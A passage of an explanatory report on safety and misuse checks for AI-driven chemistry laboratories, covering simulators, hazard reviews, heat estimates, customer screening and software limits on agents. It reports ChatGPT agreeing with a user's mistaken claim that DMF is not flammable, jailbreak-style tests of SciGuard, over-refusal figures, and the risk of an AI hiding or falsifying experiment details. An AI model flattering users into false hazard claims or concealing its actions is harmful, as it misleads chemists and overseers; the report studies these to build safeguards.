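The RABIT team in British Columbia used a cardboard mock-up with cheap robot arms as a stage between simulation and the real laboratory. Wattoo and colleagues rate the simulator as the fastest and least accurate stage, while tests in the real laboratory are the most accurate and carry the highest risk of damage. RABIT's rules caught 8 of the 16 faults that their collaborator planted in the scripts, and 12 after the team revised the rules. Adding the simulator raised the total to 13 by catching a case in which an arm silently skipped a position it couldn't reach and took a direct path into an obstacle.

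The mock-up revealed an error in RABIT's model of the arm. The software accounted for the size of the empty gripper but not the vial it was holding, so the vial hit the platform before the alarm went off. The simulator also represented every device as a box, which is a poor fit for a rounded centrifuge. A Hein Lab researcher took about three hours to describe the equipment, and correcting the description took another four. One of the errors was a position with a minus sign instead of a plus.

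Established robot software has similar faults. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) lists nine collision-detection bugs in programs built on ROS, a widely used set of robot software. One program never added an obstacle's shape to the scene the planner checked, so the robot could drive into the obstacle. Another warned of collisions with obstacles the robot wouldn't have reached.

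Even an accurate simulation goes out of date when someone moves a rack. Science Jubilee's *Tool Crash Detection*, a guide to an open-source laboratory robot, warns that "You will (almost certainly) crash your Jubilee". Its examples of causes include labware that someone forgot to remove or placed slightly out of line. A crash can require a restart, cause thousands of dollars of damage, or lead to chemical spills and crush injuries.

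Some laboratories therefore require a person to check the real deck. The software in *La Agente Óptima* won't start any chemistry until a technician has completed the setup on the robot's own computer, which the agent can't do remotely. It also won't use a robot that has no vials. Agilent's *Performing dry runs* recommends running every new protocol with empty labware first. A dry run can reveal a misplaced rack or a badly taught arm position, but it can't reveal an overflow because the vessels contain no liquid.

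### Reactions that the rehearsal leaves out

Most of these simulators model the equipment but not the chemistry. PRISM simulates neither liquids nor reactions, and ACRA's simulation passed the file that overheated methanol. An equipment simulator would also miss the 5 mol/L misprint in the neutralisation.

MATTERIX simulates only the chemical reactions that a user has entered. If two reagents would react in a way that nobody expected, the simulated vessel contains both of them, unreacted. MATTERIX doesn't simulate gases, so a procedure that mixes vinegar and baking soda in a capped vial would pass the simulation. Its main heat equations cover heaters, contact between objects and loss to the air, but not heat released by the reaction itself.

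In MATTERIX, a reaction also proceeds only within a temperature range that the user sets, which was 30 to 70 °C in one example. Above 70 °C, the simulated reaction would stop, whereas a real one would usually speed up.

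## Checking the chemistry for heat, gas and incompatible materials

Simulators such as MATTERIX leave out gases and most of the heat that reactions release, so someone has to check the chemistry separately. Chemists do this in a hazard review before they start an experiment, often drawing on what other chemists already know. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) recounts that the society founded its Committee on Chemical Safety in 1963 over concern that chemists were underusing existing safety knowledge. Howard Fawcett, an early advocate of chemical safety at the society, wrote of injuries in incidents "which could have been predicted, and therefore prevented". Software could help by looking up known hazards before every experiment, including routine ones for which a busy chemist might skip the check.

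### What the review covers

| Step | In the neutralisation | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Identify every substance | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hydroxide, the salt water they form, and anything the last run left in the reactor | Match names to registry numbers, but not recognise the contents of a mislabelled bottle |
| Read the hazard information | Both solutions can irritate or burn skin and eyes, depending on their strength | Retrieve hazard classes and safety data sheets |
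| Look up incompatible pairs | Acid and alkali react and give off heat, which is expected here | Compare each listed pair with a database |
| Estimate heat and gas | Some heat, no gas | Calculate both from the reaction and the amounts |
| Compare with the vessel | Whether the reactor loses heat as fast as the reaction produces it | Do the comparison, if someone has recorded the cooling and venting capacity |
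| Plan waste and cleaning | Whether the salt water is really neutral, and what the waste bottle already contains | Track the recorded contents of each bottle |

Sometimes identifying a substance is enough to tell whether it is dangerous. In *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, Stuart, a college safety manager, describes a rusty can of the solvent DMSO, opened in a laboratory in 1997, that had solids floating in it. Stuart first suspected explosive peroxides, which in many places would have led to a call to the bomb squad. After about an hour of searching, Stuart concluded that the solids were frozen DMSO, which solidifies near room temperature. A program with a table of melting points could have suggested this in seconds, but only if someone had entered the observation that the can contained solids.

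The review also has to cover where the work takes place. In 1984 Stuart was using another solvent, dimethylformamide (DMF), to dissolve dust filters. Someone else's samples filled the fume hood, so Stuart put the equipment at the front, where the sash couldn't close, and became dizzy after about 20 minutes. A list of the chemicals wouldn't have shown that the hood was full. The neutralisation file has no field for ventilation either, so a program that reads only the file can't check whether the work will be done in a working hood or on an open bench.

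People often skip a full review because it takes too long. Stuart reports on a 2022 workshop at the University of Minnesota where laboratory workers compared several methods and wanted one that took at most five minutes. They found a detailed form useful but too slow to use for every protocol. Asking "what if?" questions raised new safety questions for more than 80 percent of respondents. For the neutralisation, a chemist might ask what happens if the stirrer stops, or if the acid bottle contains something else. A language model can quickly produce dozens of such questions, but someone still has to answer them.

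### Hazard classes and safety data sheets

The Globally Harmonized System (GHS) is a United Nations scheme that sorts chemical hazards into classes such as flammable liquids, gases under pressure and acute toxicity. Each class has standard warning sentences, usually with the signal word "Danger" for severe hazards ("Toxic if swallowed") or "Warning" for lesser ones ("Harmful if swallowed"). *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for finding safety risks in molecules designed by AI, includes a table of these sentences. Software can use the classes, for instance by refusing to heat any flammable liquid in an open vessel.

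Finding a solution's hazard class requires its concentration as well as the chemical's name. Sodium hydroxide is near the border between irritant and corrosive at 0.5 mol/L and severely corrosive at 5 mol/L. A program that looks up only "sodium hydroxide" gets the same result for both, usually the entry for the pure solid. It therefore gives an unnecessarily strong warning for the correct file and the same warning for the file with the misplaced decimal point.

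A supplier's safety data sheet covers a product's properties, storage, incompatible materials and what to do after a spill. The sheets have standard headings, but suppliers fill them in differently. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (Grill, Bayer and Berlinger, 2026) tested language models at turning the sheets into structured data because traditional rule-based software fails on the varied formats. A model can copy a number wrongly, so the software should keep the sentence each value came from. A reviewer can then check a flash point, the lowest temperature at which a liquid's vapour can ignite, without reading the whole sheet.

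Even a perfectly extracted safety data sheet describes one product and can't cover everything a laboratory might mix with it. The ACS Publications event notice *Cómo incorporar información sobre seguridad química en tu trabajo* (2026) lists the limitations of data sheets and inconsistent national regulations among the difficulties chemists face when they write about safety. A laboratory that shares procedures across borders may therefore find different classifications for the same product.

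### Incompatible pairs and the Chemical Safety Library

The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of substances. Ten substances make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The list of substances to check should include cleaning liquids, residues, and tubing and vessel materials, which written procedures rarely mention.

Stuart and colleagues at Minnesota identified 13 databases for different kinds of laboratory staff, and recommend four free ones to everybody.

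| Source | What it offers | Main limit for checking a robot's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| PubChem | Properties, hazard information and safety summaries for single substances | Some entries have no reactivity profile |
| CAMEO Chemicals | Hazards, emergency advice and a tool that predicts reactions between chemicals | Its predictions don't take account of amounts or concentrations |
| CAS Common Chemistry | Names, registry numbers and basic properties | It covers common and frequently regulated chemicals |
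| Chemical Safety Library | Reports of hazardous reactions | It depends on volunteers |

CAMEO Chemicals, run by US government agencies, predicts the hazards of mixing two chemicals by assigning each to reactive groups, such as acids or bases, and looking up how those groups react. It can therefore cover pairs that nobody has tested, but it gives the same warning for mixing an acid with a base, whatever their concentrations.

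These groups seem to work well for deciding which chemicals to store together. *Comparative evaluation of chemical segregation methods* compared seven ways of sorting a laboratory's chemicals, using an index based on how many pairs in each storage group were incompatible or needed caution. Sorting by the reactive groups from NOAA, one of the agencies behind CAMEO, gave the lowest average index, 22.68, compared with 47.78 for the laboratory's existing method. Moving six highly reactive chemicals into separate storage and merging compatible groups reduced the average to 13.56. The index doesn't measure accidents, but a laboratory could use the same rules to decide which bottles may share a robot's deck.

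The Chemical Safety Library began with fires at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb. According to Stuart, two fires in one year involved a synthesis from a patent. One reagent had to be in pellets because the powder dissolved too fast and the reaction caught fire, but the patent didn't mention this. The company's chemists suggested that drug firms share such information through the Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit industry group. A language model that translated the patent faithfully would also have omitted the requirement to use pellets.

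Anyone can report a hazardous reaction to the Chemical Safety Library, from experience or from the literature, in less than ten minutes. Durbin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Chemical Safety Library*, also tried to find reactions to add using software. They downloaded reactivity profiles from PubChem, kept the sentences that contained hazard words such as "explosive" or "flammable", and listed the chemicals in each sentence so that someone could enter the reaction by hand. They left reactions of three or more reagents for later.

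A dangerous mixture could be missed at any of these stages. Chemists may never have tried the combination, or may have had an accident and not reported it. PubChem might have no profile for the substance, the profile might describe the danger in different words, or nobody might have typed in the entry. A missing entry therefore doesn't show that a mixture is safe. Software that finds nothing should return "no record found" rather than "no incompatibility", which a person may read as approval.

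Shared waste bottles can combine chemicals that no single procedure mixes. For example, if the neutralisation ends slightly acidic and the robot pumps the liquid into a shared waste bottle, leftover baking-soda solution from another experiment will release carbon dioxide when it is added. Both procedures could pass their own reviews, so software has to track what each bottle contains and check it against the next liquid to go in. A vented cap also lets gas escape if that record is wrong.

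### Estimating the heat

Knowing that two substances react doesn't tell a chemist how hot the mixture will get. The usual starting point is the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount by which the mixture would warm if no heat escaped:

ΔT = Q / (m × c)

Here Q is the heat released, m is the mass of the mixture and c is its specific heat, the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one kelvin. A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius.

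Neutralising a strong acid with a strong alkali releases about 57 kilojoules per mole. The running example neutralises 0.25 moles, so the heat released, Q, is 0.25 × 57, or about 14.25 kilojoules. The litre of liquid weighs about a kilogram, and water has a specific heat of about 4.18 kilojoules per kilogram per kelvin. The temperature therefore rises by 14.25 / (1 × 4.18), or about 3.4 K.

Now suppose someone types 5 mol/L for both solutions and prepares them from the file. The reaction neutralises 2.5 moles and releases 142.5 kilojoules, enough to warm the liquid by about 34 K, from 20 to 54 °C. The actual rise would be slightly higher, because concentrated salt water needs a little less heat per litre to warm than pure water. The misplaced decimal point has increased the heat tenfold, yet the file still passes the syntax check. It also passes a check that compares the amounts of acid and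 alkali, because they still match.

If the sodium hydroxide is ten times too strong but the acid is correct, as in the earlier misprint, the heat hardly changes because the acid runs out first. A heat calculation would miss that error, so a laboratory also needs to compare the amounts of acid and sodium hydroxide.

In practice some of the heat escapes while the pump is adding the alkali. If the addition takes half an hour, the correct solutions release heat at an average of 8 watts and the strong ones at 79 watts. A cooling jacket that removes 40 watts can easily keep up with the correct solutions, but it removes only about half the heat from the strong ones, and the liquid warms by about 17 K. Adding the strong solutions over an hour instead would halve the average rate of heat release, to about what the jacket can remove.

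Adding a reagent slowly helps only if it reacts about as fast as it is added. If the stirrer stops, alkali can collect at the bottom of the reactor without reacting. When the stirrer restarts, the collected alkali reacts almost at once and releases heat far faster than the jacket can remove it. Software that restarts a stalled stirrer could trigger this release unless it stops the pump as soon as stirring fails. Unreacted material can also build up despite good stirring if the reaction is slow.

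The adiabatic temperature rise estimates how much the temperature could increase if cooling fails or everything reacts at once. Process engineers add it to the working temperature and compare the total with the temperature at which the solvent boils or the mixture starts to decompose. Decomposition can release more heat, so a reaction that causes a modest temperature rise may still trigger a larger one.

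The calculation needs a heat of reaction, which textbooks give for neutralisation. For a new reaction, chemists can estimate it from tables or similar reactions, or measure it on a small sample in a calorimeter. The calculation also needs the right concentrations. If a model supplied a wrong concentration, as happened with ammonia in the AutoLabs tests by Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025), the calculated heat would be wrong even if the arithmetic were exact.

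### Gas and venting

Chemists use much the same method to estimate how much gas a reaction will release. Ten millilitres of ordinary vinegar contains about 0.008 moles of acetic acid. Reacting the acid with enough baking soda releases the same number of moles of carbon dioxide. This gas takes up about 200 millilitres at room temperature, twenty times the volume of the vinegar, and escapes if the beaker is open.

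For a vented vessel, the reviewer compares the fastest rate at which gas could form with the rate at which the vent can release it. Foam can also block a narrow vent or carry liquid into it. For the capped vial, a program can block the step without calculating exactly how much gas forms, as long as the reaction makes an appreciable amount and the record lists the vessel as closed. However, the program would need data showing that vinegar and baking soda make gas.

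### Why scale matters

The adiabatic temperature rise depends on concentration, not volume. A thimbleful and a tankful of the neutralisation mixture would both warm by 3.4 K if no heat escaped. In practice the tankful gets warmer than the thimbleful because it has less surface area per litre to lose heat through.

Doubling every dimension of a reactor increases its volume eightfold but its cooling surface only fourfold. With the strong solutions, the larger reactor has eight times as much heat to remove, but the same kind of jacket removes only four times as much, 160 watts instead of 40, so the addition has to take about two hours instead of one. In a 1,000-litre reactor, with ten times the original dimensions, it would take about ten hours.

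A language model can make a procedure unsafe by scaling up only the volumes. If a researcher asks to repeat a neutralisation at eight times the scale, the model may change both volumes correctly but leave the addition time at 30 minutes. Every field would still have a valid value, but the reaction would release heat much faster than the cooling jacket could remove it. A vent that was adequate for the small vessel may also be too narrow for eight times as much gas.

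Small experiments can hide how much heat a reaction releases. A well holding 0.2 millilitres, as in the dye-forming screen by Liu and colleagues, has about 17 times as much surface per millilitre as a one-litre vessel of the same shape. Heat escapes so quickly that the reaction may hardly seem to warm. A thousand successful runs in a plate are therefore poor evidence about what would happen in a flask, even though they are good evidence about the product. A laboratory should repeat the heat check whenever the volume, vessel or addition time changes, even if the chemistry stays the same.

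### Fixed rules and model judgement

Many of these checks can run as fixed rules. For example, a laboratory might refuse any procedure with an adiabatic temperature rise above 10 K unless a chemist has reviewed the cooling. This rule would pass the correct neutralisation and stop the one with two wrong concentrations. A fixed rule gives the same result for the same procedure every time, and anyone can read it, see why it stopped a run and argue for a different limit.

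Rules cover only what someone thought to include. A card from the University of Pennsylvania links parts of a molecule to possible hazards, such as peroxides to explosivity. Its makers simplified it and describe it as "not an exhaustive list". Broad rules also cause false alarms. A rule against mixing acids with alkalis would stop every neutralisation, and staff who have to override it every day may stop reading its warnings.

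Language models can check for hazards that no rule covers, and they can use information written in ordinary prose. For instance, they may flag that a procedure calls for a reagent in pellets when the stockroom lists only powder. But they can also report hazards that don't exist, or omit real ones, as the models tested in LabSafety Bench did.

A model may also accept a confident user's mistaken correction. When Stuart asked ChatGPT about DMF in 2023, it described the solvent as "highly flammable". Stuart objected that DMF's GHS classification doesn't include flammability. ChatGPT apologised and agreed, saying it had reviewed the available data sheets. But Stuart's own slides list DMF's flash point as 136 °F (about 58 °C), and GHS classifies liquids with flash points up to 60 °C as flammable. DMF is therefore flammable, though not "highly flammable", and ChatGPT was wrong to agree that it wasn't.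 ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, but a laboratory can avoid this kind of error by using ordinary code to compare the flash point with the threshold.

Longer answers can make a model's review harder to check. *ChEmREF* (2025) tested models on guidance for chemical emergencies. Its team read 20 answers from GPT-4o and found that they often went beyond the question and the official guidebook. Asked about the fire hazard of one chemical, for example, GPT-4o also discussed evacuation distances and protective equipment. The team took this as a sign that the model understood how the hazards are connected, which may be right, but the additions also give a reviewer more statements to verify. *ChEmREF* scored answers on this task by how closely their meaning matched the reference text, so a wrong distance might hardly lower the score.

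Several systems combine a model with look-ups. *SciToolAgent* (2025) demonstrated such a system on the classroom synthesis of aspirin from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. The agent predicted the product, found its registry number and retrieved its safety information from PubChem. Two other agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, ran no safety check on the same task. SciToolAgent's check is better than none, but it covers only the product. Acetic anhydride is corrosive, flammable and more hazardous than aspirin, and a page about aspirin wouldn't mention it or the heat of the reaction.

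*Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) describes tools that Claude Opus 5.5 can use to check compatibility. One compares a compound with a list of substances the agent names, identifies which ones attack it and sorts them by severity. If the agent leaves the cleaning solvent off the list, the tool won't check it. Another tool stores facts about a compound along with the paper or web page they came from, and its instructions prohibit the agent from entering facts from memory. A model could ignore that instruction, but a person can check the cited source to see whether it did.

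Other tools assess different hazards. *O-QT assistant* uses several agents to write reports from the OECD QSAR Toolbox, a program that regulators use to estimate toxicity, partly from data on similar chemicals. These reports can help a laboratory choose gloves and ventilation, but they don't predict whether a flask will overheat. *Design of an Artificial Intelligence Agent for Inherent Safety Assessment* (Alviz-Meza and González-Delgado, 2026) compares the effectiveness and cost of language models for assessing the inherent safety of avocado biorefineries. Inherent safety means removing a hazard from a design, for instance by using a weaker solution, instead of adding equipment to control it.

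El Agente Seguro, which Kang, Leong and colleagues posted on the preprint server ChemRxiv in June 2026, is an agent built for chemical safety. Liu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Kang's, suggest adding it to their laboratory system. Their software currently checks whether its agent has permission to use an instrument and whether the instrument is free, but not whether the experiment is hazardous. In the dye-forming screen, that agent proposed the oxidants and their amounts, and experimental chemists reviewed the design. People also prepared the plate, so the agent controlled only the measurements.

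Liu and colleagues would run the hazard assessment before a researcher approves the limits for a series of experiments. After that approval, their agent can act without asking about each step. If a future version also chose and mixed the reagents, the assessment would have to cover every combination, concentration and volume that the limits allow, or run again before each new mixture.

When a laboratory uses both rules and a model, it is safer to let the model add warnings but not cancel those from the rules. If the heat rule stops the neutralisation at 5 mol/L, the model can flag that the intended value was probably 0.5, and a chemist can correct the file. If the model could overrule the limit, a plausible but wrong explanation from the model would be enough to start the pump.

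## Screening for prohibited products and checking who is asking

A procedure can pass every check described so far, including those for valid units and heat removal, even when the customer has no legal right to make the product. A company with the right permit might submit an identical file, so software that reads only the file can't tell the lawful order from the unlawful one.

*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review by Tobias and Wahab (2025) in Royal Society Open Science, uses "safety" to mean preventing unintentional harm and "security" to mean preventing intentional harm. In practice, the main difference is whether the checker can trust what people tell it. A chemist who wants to avoid a fire has good reason to enter the correct concentration, but someone planning harm may lie about the material, the purpose or their identity. Safeguards against misuse therefore need information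 that the person asking doesn't control, such as a permit or an employer's confirmation.

### Refusal by the model

The model can refuse to help, and its developer can withhold a capability from most users. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), the company does not make protein design or other research-biology capabilities generally available in its most capable model.

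Researchers found that several early chemistry systems had incomplete safeguards. *Controlling Risks of AI in Chemical Science with Agents* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2023) presents one response, SciGuard, which is a separate layer between the user and the scientific models. A language model first works out what the user seems to want. It then looks up regulations and chemical databases, runs tools such as toxicity predictors if needed, and decides whether to answer, ask for confirmation or refuse. SciGuard also stores earlier requests so it can consider a series of questions together.

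Jiyan He and colleagues tested SciGuard on 432 harmful requests and 115 ordinary ones about chemistry and biology. Language models graded the answers from 1 to 5, and human graders who checked a sample of them largely agreed with the scores. A separate test measured knowledge of chemical hazards and safe handling.

| System | Harmlessness on harmful requests | Helpfulness on ordinary requests | Knowledge questions right (%) |
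|---|---|---|---|
| SciGuard, using GPT-4 | 5.00 | 4.7 | 90.0 |
| ChemCrow, using GPT-4 | 4.92 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 4.89 | 4.4 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 4.95 | 4.9 | 55.0 |
| A program that refuses everything | not tested | 1.0 | not tested |

An average of 5.00 over 432 requests means that SciGuard lost at most two points in total, while GPT-4 alone lost about 48. GPT-4 was already so close to the maximum that the test leaves little room to compare good systems. The scores measure how harmless an answer was, so they are not refusal rates.

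SciGuard's protection depends heavily on the model inside it. He et al. also ran tests with 60 requests written to get past a model's rules. SciGuard scored 5.00 on them with GPT-4, but only 3.43 with Mixtral, a weaker open model. A much simpler defence, which reminds GPT-4 to answer responsibly, also scored 5.00. SciGuard's look-ups helped more with legal knowledge. It answered 59 of 70 questions about regulations correctly, compared with 48 for GPT-4 alone, but 11 wrong answers are still too many for it to replace a compliance officer.

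He and colleagues acknowledge that SciGuard's judgement depends partly on what users say, which may be incomplete or deliberately false. The models they tested are now old, although the study did not appear in a journal, *AI for Science*, until 2025. A laboratory can't rely on refusals alone, because the procedures it receives may come from a different model or a person.

### Refusing legitimate work

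A program that refuses every request is harmless but useless, so any practical safeguard must accept some risk of helping the wrong person or turning away the right one. Nanowerk's *Agent safeguard shows AI can tackle chemistry without courting disaster* (2025) notes in its discussion of SciGuard that systems that block too much may slow research. He et al. list wrongly restricting safe substances among the errors that need more study.

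SciGuard scored 3 or lower for helpfulness on 10 of the 115 ordinary requests, compared with 20 for GPT-4 alone. Some of these low scores may reflect poor answers rather than refusals. Llama 2 had only four scores that low, although it got nearly half of the knowledge questions wrong, so the graders may have rewarded answers that sounded helpful. A false refusal can also make a laboratory less safe, because chemists who ask about a toxic reagent often want to know how to store it or clean up a spill, and they may go ahead without the answer.

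False alarms matter even more when harmful orders are rare. Suppose a remote laboratory receives 10,000 orders a year, two of them malicious. Its screening software flags both, along with 1 percent of the legitimate orders:

share of flagged orders that are malicious = 2 / (2 + 100) ≈ 2 percent

If the laboratory refused every flagged order, it would turn away about 100 honest customers to stop two offenders. Having a person review each flagged order for 15 minutes would take about 25 hours a year. That is manageable, but at a false-alarm rate of 20 percent the reviews would take about 500 hours a year.

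### Checking the order and the materials

Software can compare the reagents and the intended product with lists of controlled substances, some of which come from national drug laws. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement with 43 participants including the European Union, maintains other lists for export controls on materials and equipment that could contribute to chemical or biological weapons. Many listed substances have lawful uses, so a match should usually prompt a question about permits before anyone refuses the order.

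Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* (2023) prohibits customers from making or researching illicit substances unless they have all the necessary permissions, and requires them to supply documents for each restricted material. Customers must also describe their samples truthfully. If a sample contains a potentially hazardous substance that is new to the laboratory's system, Emerald has to certify the customer's description before accepting the sample. The company may inspect any experiment, refuse to run it for any reason, and suspend or permanently ban the customer. The agreement gives no figures for how often Emerald's staff inspect orders or how many they refuse.

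Under the same agreement, only human beings may use the laboratory, through its interface and the software connections that Emerald provides. Automated access beyond the intended use requires prior written permission, so a customer who wants an agent to submit experiments on its own would probably have to ask first. That would give Emerald a chance to find out who is responsible for the agent.

Lists of prohibited products work less well for research on new substances. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, write that companies have few warning signs when an order involves nothing on a list. Their paper, for a European network of arms-control institutes, also finds that export controls fit remote laboratories poorly. Countries disagree about whether giving a foreign customer online access to controlled software counts as an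 export, and they generally exempt basic scientific research from the controls.

A laboratory can also restrict which materials enter and leave it. LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration* reports that Ginkgo's cloud laboratory accepts no biological samples from customers and sends them no physical materials. Customers submit a design and receive data. At launch, they could choose from only three certified protocols. These rules prevent customers from taking away a dangerous product, though the data could still help someone with bad intentions. They also exclude honest researchers who need to test their own samples.

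Stock records provide another check, even if everyone involved has permission to order the chemicals. Each run of the neutralisation uses half a litre of hydrochloric acid. If a laboratory bought 10 litres and its robots recorded 12 runs, 4 litres should remain. If only 3 remain, someone should find out why. The missing litre was most likely spilled or used in an unrecorded run, but the same count would reveal a theft.

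### Checking the customer

Cloud laboratories generally ask new customers for personal details, a company or university affiliation and payment information. Brockmann and colleagues question how well providers can verify these answers. They expect such checks to hinder individuals and small groups more than states or state-backed groups. Start-ups may also have few staff to do the checking. Cloud laboratories in the United States have reported that working with government authorities enabled them to strengthen their vetting of customers and the security of experiments.

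*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a more formal system for biological AI tools, modelled on the checks banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and be responsible for vetting them. Software would screen the tools' output for dangerous biological sequences, and the system would also look for behaviour that doesn't match the research a user has declared. The proposal needs no new laws and would let approved scientists keep their access. A chemistry laboratory could adapt it by screening products instead of sequences. Scientists without an institution to vouch for them, including some at young companies, would need another way to qualify.

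These checks work better if providers share them, because a customer one company rejects can otherwise try another. Companies that make DNA to order faced this problem earlier and formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members now have up to 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity for gene-length DNA, and they follow a common protocol for screening orders and customers. Brockmann and colleagues note that a major cloud-laboratory provider has joined, along with several companies that run automated biology facilities. However, the protocol concerns DNA, so a laboratory that makes chemicals would still need its own rules for them.

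### Records and human approval

An automated laboratory records each action and its results, which a chemist with a paper notebook may not. Investigators can use these records to reconstruct what a customer ordered and what the machines made, but the records deter only people who expect someone to read them. Proving a crime may still be difficult, because prosecutors in many countries have to show that someone intended to break export rules. Brockmann and colleagues point out that this is hard when no person took part after the experiment was set up.

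Tobias and Wahab recommend that, before each run, named people who understand the experiment review, approve and take responsibility for every plan and all the code. They also recommend that the system then prevent anyone from changing either. To make the review manageable, they ask developers to add visual symbols and short plain-language summaries. A summary of the neutralisation might give the two solutions, their concentrations and the expected product, which a reviewer could compare with the customer's stated purpose. The review would be weaker if the model that wrote the procedure also wrote the summary.

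Tobias and Wahab also recommend alarms for unauthorised access and for the unexpected production of hazardous materials. They say a human supervisor should be able to stop any run that shows signs of malice, including attempts by the AI system to hide or falsify details of an experiment, and the laboratory should report such events to the authorities. They would standardise technical safeguards that prove clearly beneficial, and possibly make them compulsory. They also want legal responsibility to stay with people, because no legal system holds a machine liable for damage. Their review gives no data on how often human approval catches a harmful order, so these recommendations rest on the reviewers' judgement.

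### How far automation lowers the skill barrier

Coscientist's developers studied how their system, which used GPT-4 to run reactions on a liquid handler, could be misused. They concluded that it "significantly reduces the entry barrier for ill-intentioned low-knowledge actors" (quoted in Tobias and Wahab). They also considered a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than machines that are only connected remotely, because the provider adds its own screening.

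Newer research on biology supports part of this concern. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents at RAND, an American research institute. The agents could choose specialist biology software and start using it, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. Designing something that works requires much more than starting a program, and the team recommends testing the agents' design abilities next.

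A forum post from early 2026, *no there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, argues that people overestimate how much a remote laboratory would help an offender. It counts only a handful of commercial providers and reports that Emerald's contracts start above $250,000 a year. New customers have to adapt their protocol to the provider's software, usually with help from its staff, who ask about the purpose of the work. Even Ginkgo's project with OpenAI required its engineers to adjust reagents by hand. The post describes contract research companies, where people do the experiments, as a greater concern, but it still supports developing safeguards for cloud laboratories now.

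Brockmann and colleagues take a position between these two. They think a cloud laboratory could help with developing and testing a weapon, especially for a group that lacks equipment and trained staff, but they think it very unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production undetected. An offender would still need materials, practical experience and a way to cause harm with the product.

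None of these works measures how much an automated laboratory helps an unskilled person, so the size of the effect is a matter of judgement. Most of the evidence also comes from biology. Tobias and Wahab note that the small quantities in self-driving laboratories limit the harm from most chemical incidents, whereas a small amount of a living organism can multiply. The biological estimates may therefore overstate the danger from a robot that makes a few millilitres at a time, although that much of a very toxic substance can still injure people.

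The sceptical case could weaken as the equipment becomes cheaper and easier to use. The forum post mentions liquid handlers that cost about $16,000 and run on free software, though their owners still need laboratory skills and often have to fix hardware problems. A university that buys one has no outside provider to question an unusual order, so its own staff have to check the users, purchases and stock.

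## Limiting what the model can make the equipment do

An agent running a series of experiments keeps making new requests after a person has approved its limits, and some of those requests will be wrong. Laboratories therefore put ordinary software between the agent and the equipment. The software checks each action the agent proposes against fixed limits and sends a command only if the action is within them.

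Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, recommend treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Their advice draws on agents in use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend enforcing physical limits in the equipment's built-in software or control system wherever possible, and otherwise in fixed code that every request must pass through.

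Aircraft engineers already use this arrangement. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple safety mechanism that checks commands from a pilot or a complicated controller, passes safe ones on unchanged, and alters or replaces unsafe ones. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter jet. The aircraft's software detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up.

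The safety mechanism works the same way whatever sends the commands, so engineers don't have to verify it again when the controller changes. A laboratory can therefore replace its language model with a newer one and keep the same checks. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a safety mechanism.

### The Toronto agent and its checks

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto described an agent that chooses samples, one of the most fully documented examples in chemistry. Its instrument separates the components of a mixture and identifies them by mass, using one injection of a sample for each measurement.

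Before a series of measurements, which the team calls a campaign, the agent drafts a set of limits. They cover the objective, the way of scoring results, the analytical method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the wells it may sample. A researcher approves these limits once and separately switches on agent execution. Every request then goes through a chain of checks:

1. On the laboratory server, software confirms that the emergency stop is off, that execution is on and that the request fits the approved limits.
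2. The database service confirms that the agent has access to the project and that the sample exists. It then creates a record for the measurement.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer claims the instrument, so that two sessions can't submit runs at once. It accepts only methods on an allow-list, and it refuses the request if the queue is full or the instrument isn't ready.
4. Immediately after submission, software checks whether the run failed to start.

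Each refusal comes with a reason, so the agent can correct the request or wait. The agent can't approve its own campaign, delete records or edit the log of its actions.

The injection limit applies only to the campaign. The instrument ran 12 injections outside it, 11 of them before the researcher approved the campaign, and none counted towards the limit. That matters little for 0.2-microlitre samples, but a laboratory limiting the use of a hazardous reagent would need to count every use, including those that people start by hand.

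### Twelve refusals in 465 tool calls

During the physical campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The same call kept repeating | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
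| The researcher had not switched on execution | 1 | Laboratory server |
| The instrument's queue of 20 runs was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher and the agent were still setting up. Most of the 465 tool calls read or analysed data, so 12 in 465 understates how often the agent's attempts to use the instrument went wrong. Ten of the refusals concerned submissions of wells, while 31 of the agent's injections went through.

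The refusals prevented wasted injections and conflicts over the instrument, but none stopped a dangerous action. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or tried to exceed the injection limit, so the campaign didn't test how those checks respond to a violation. It did test the execution switch. When the software refused an injection because execution was off, the agent posted the request in the project's chat room for the researcher instead.

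A later refusal, which is not in the table, shows why some checks belong on the instrument's own computer. The agent tried to repeat a measurement while the instrument was already running from the manufacturer's software. The service on the instrument computer detected this and refused the request. Checking the request against the campaign's approved limits would not have revealed the conflict, because those limits contain no information about who else is using the instrument.

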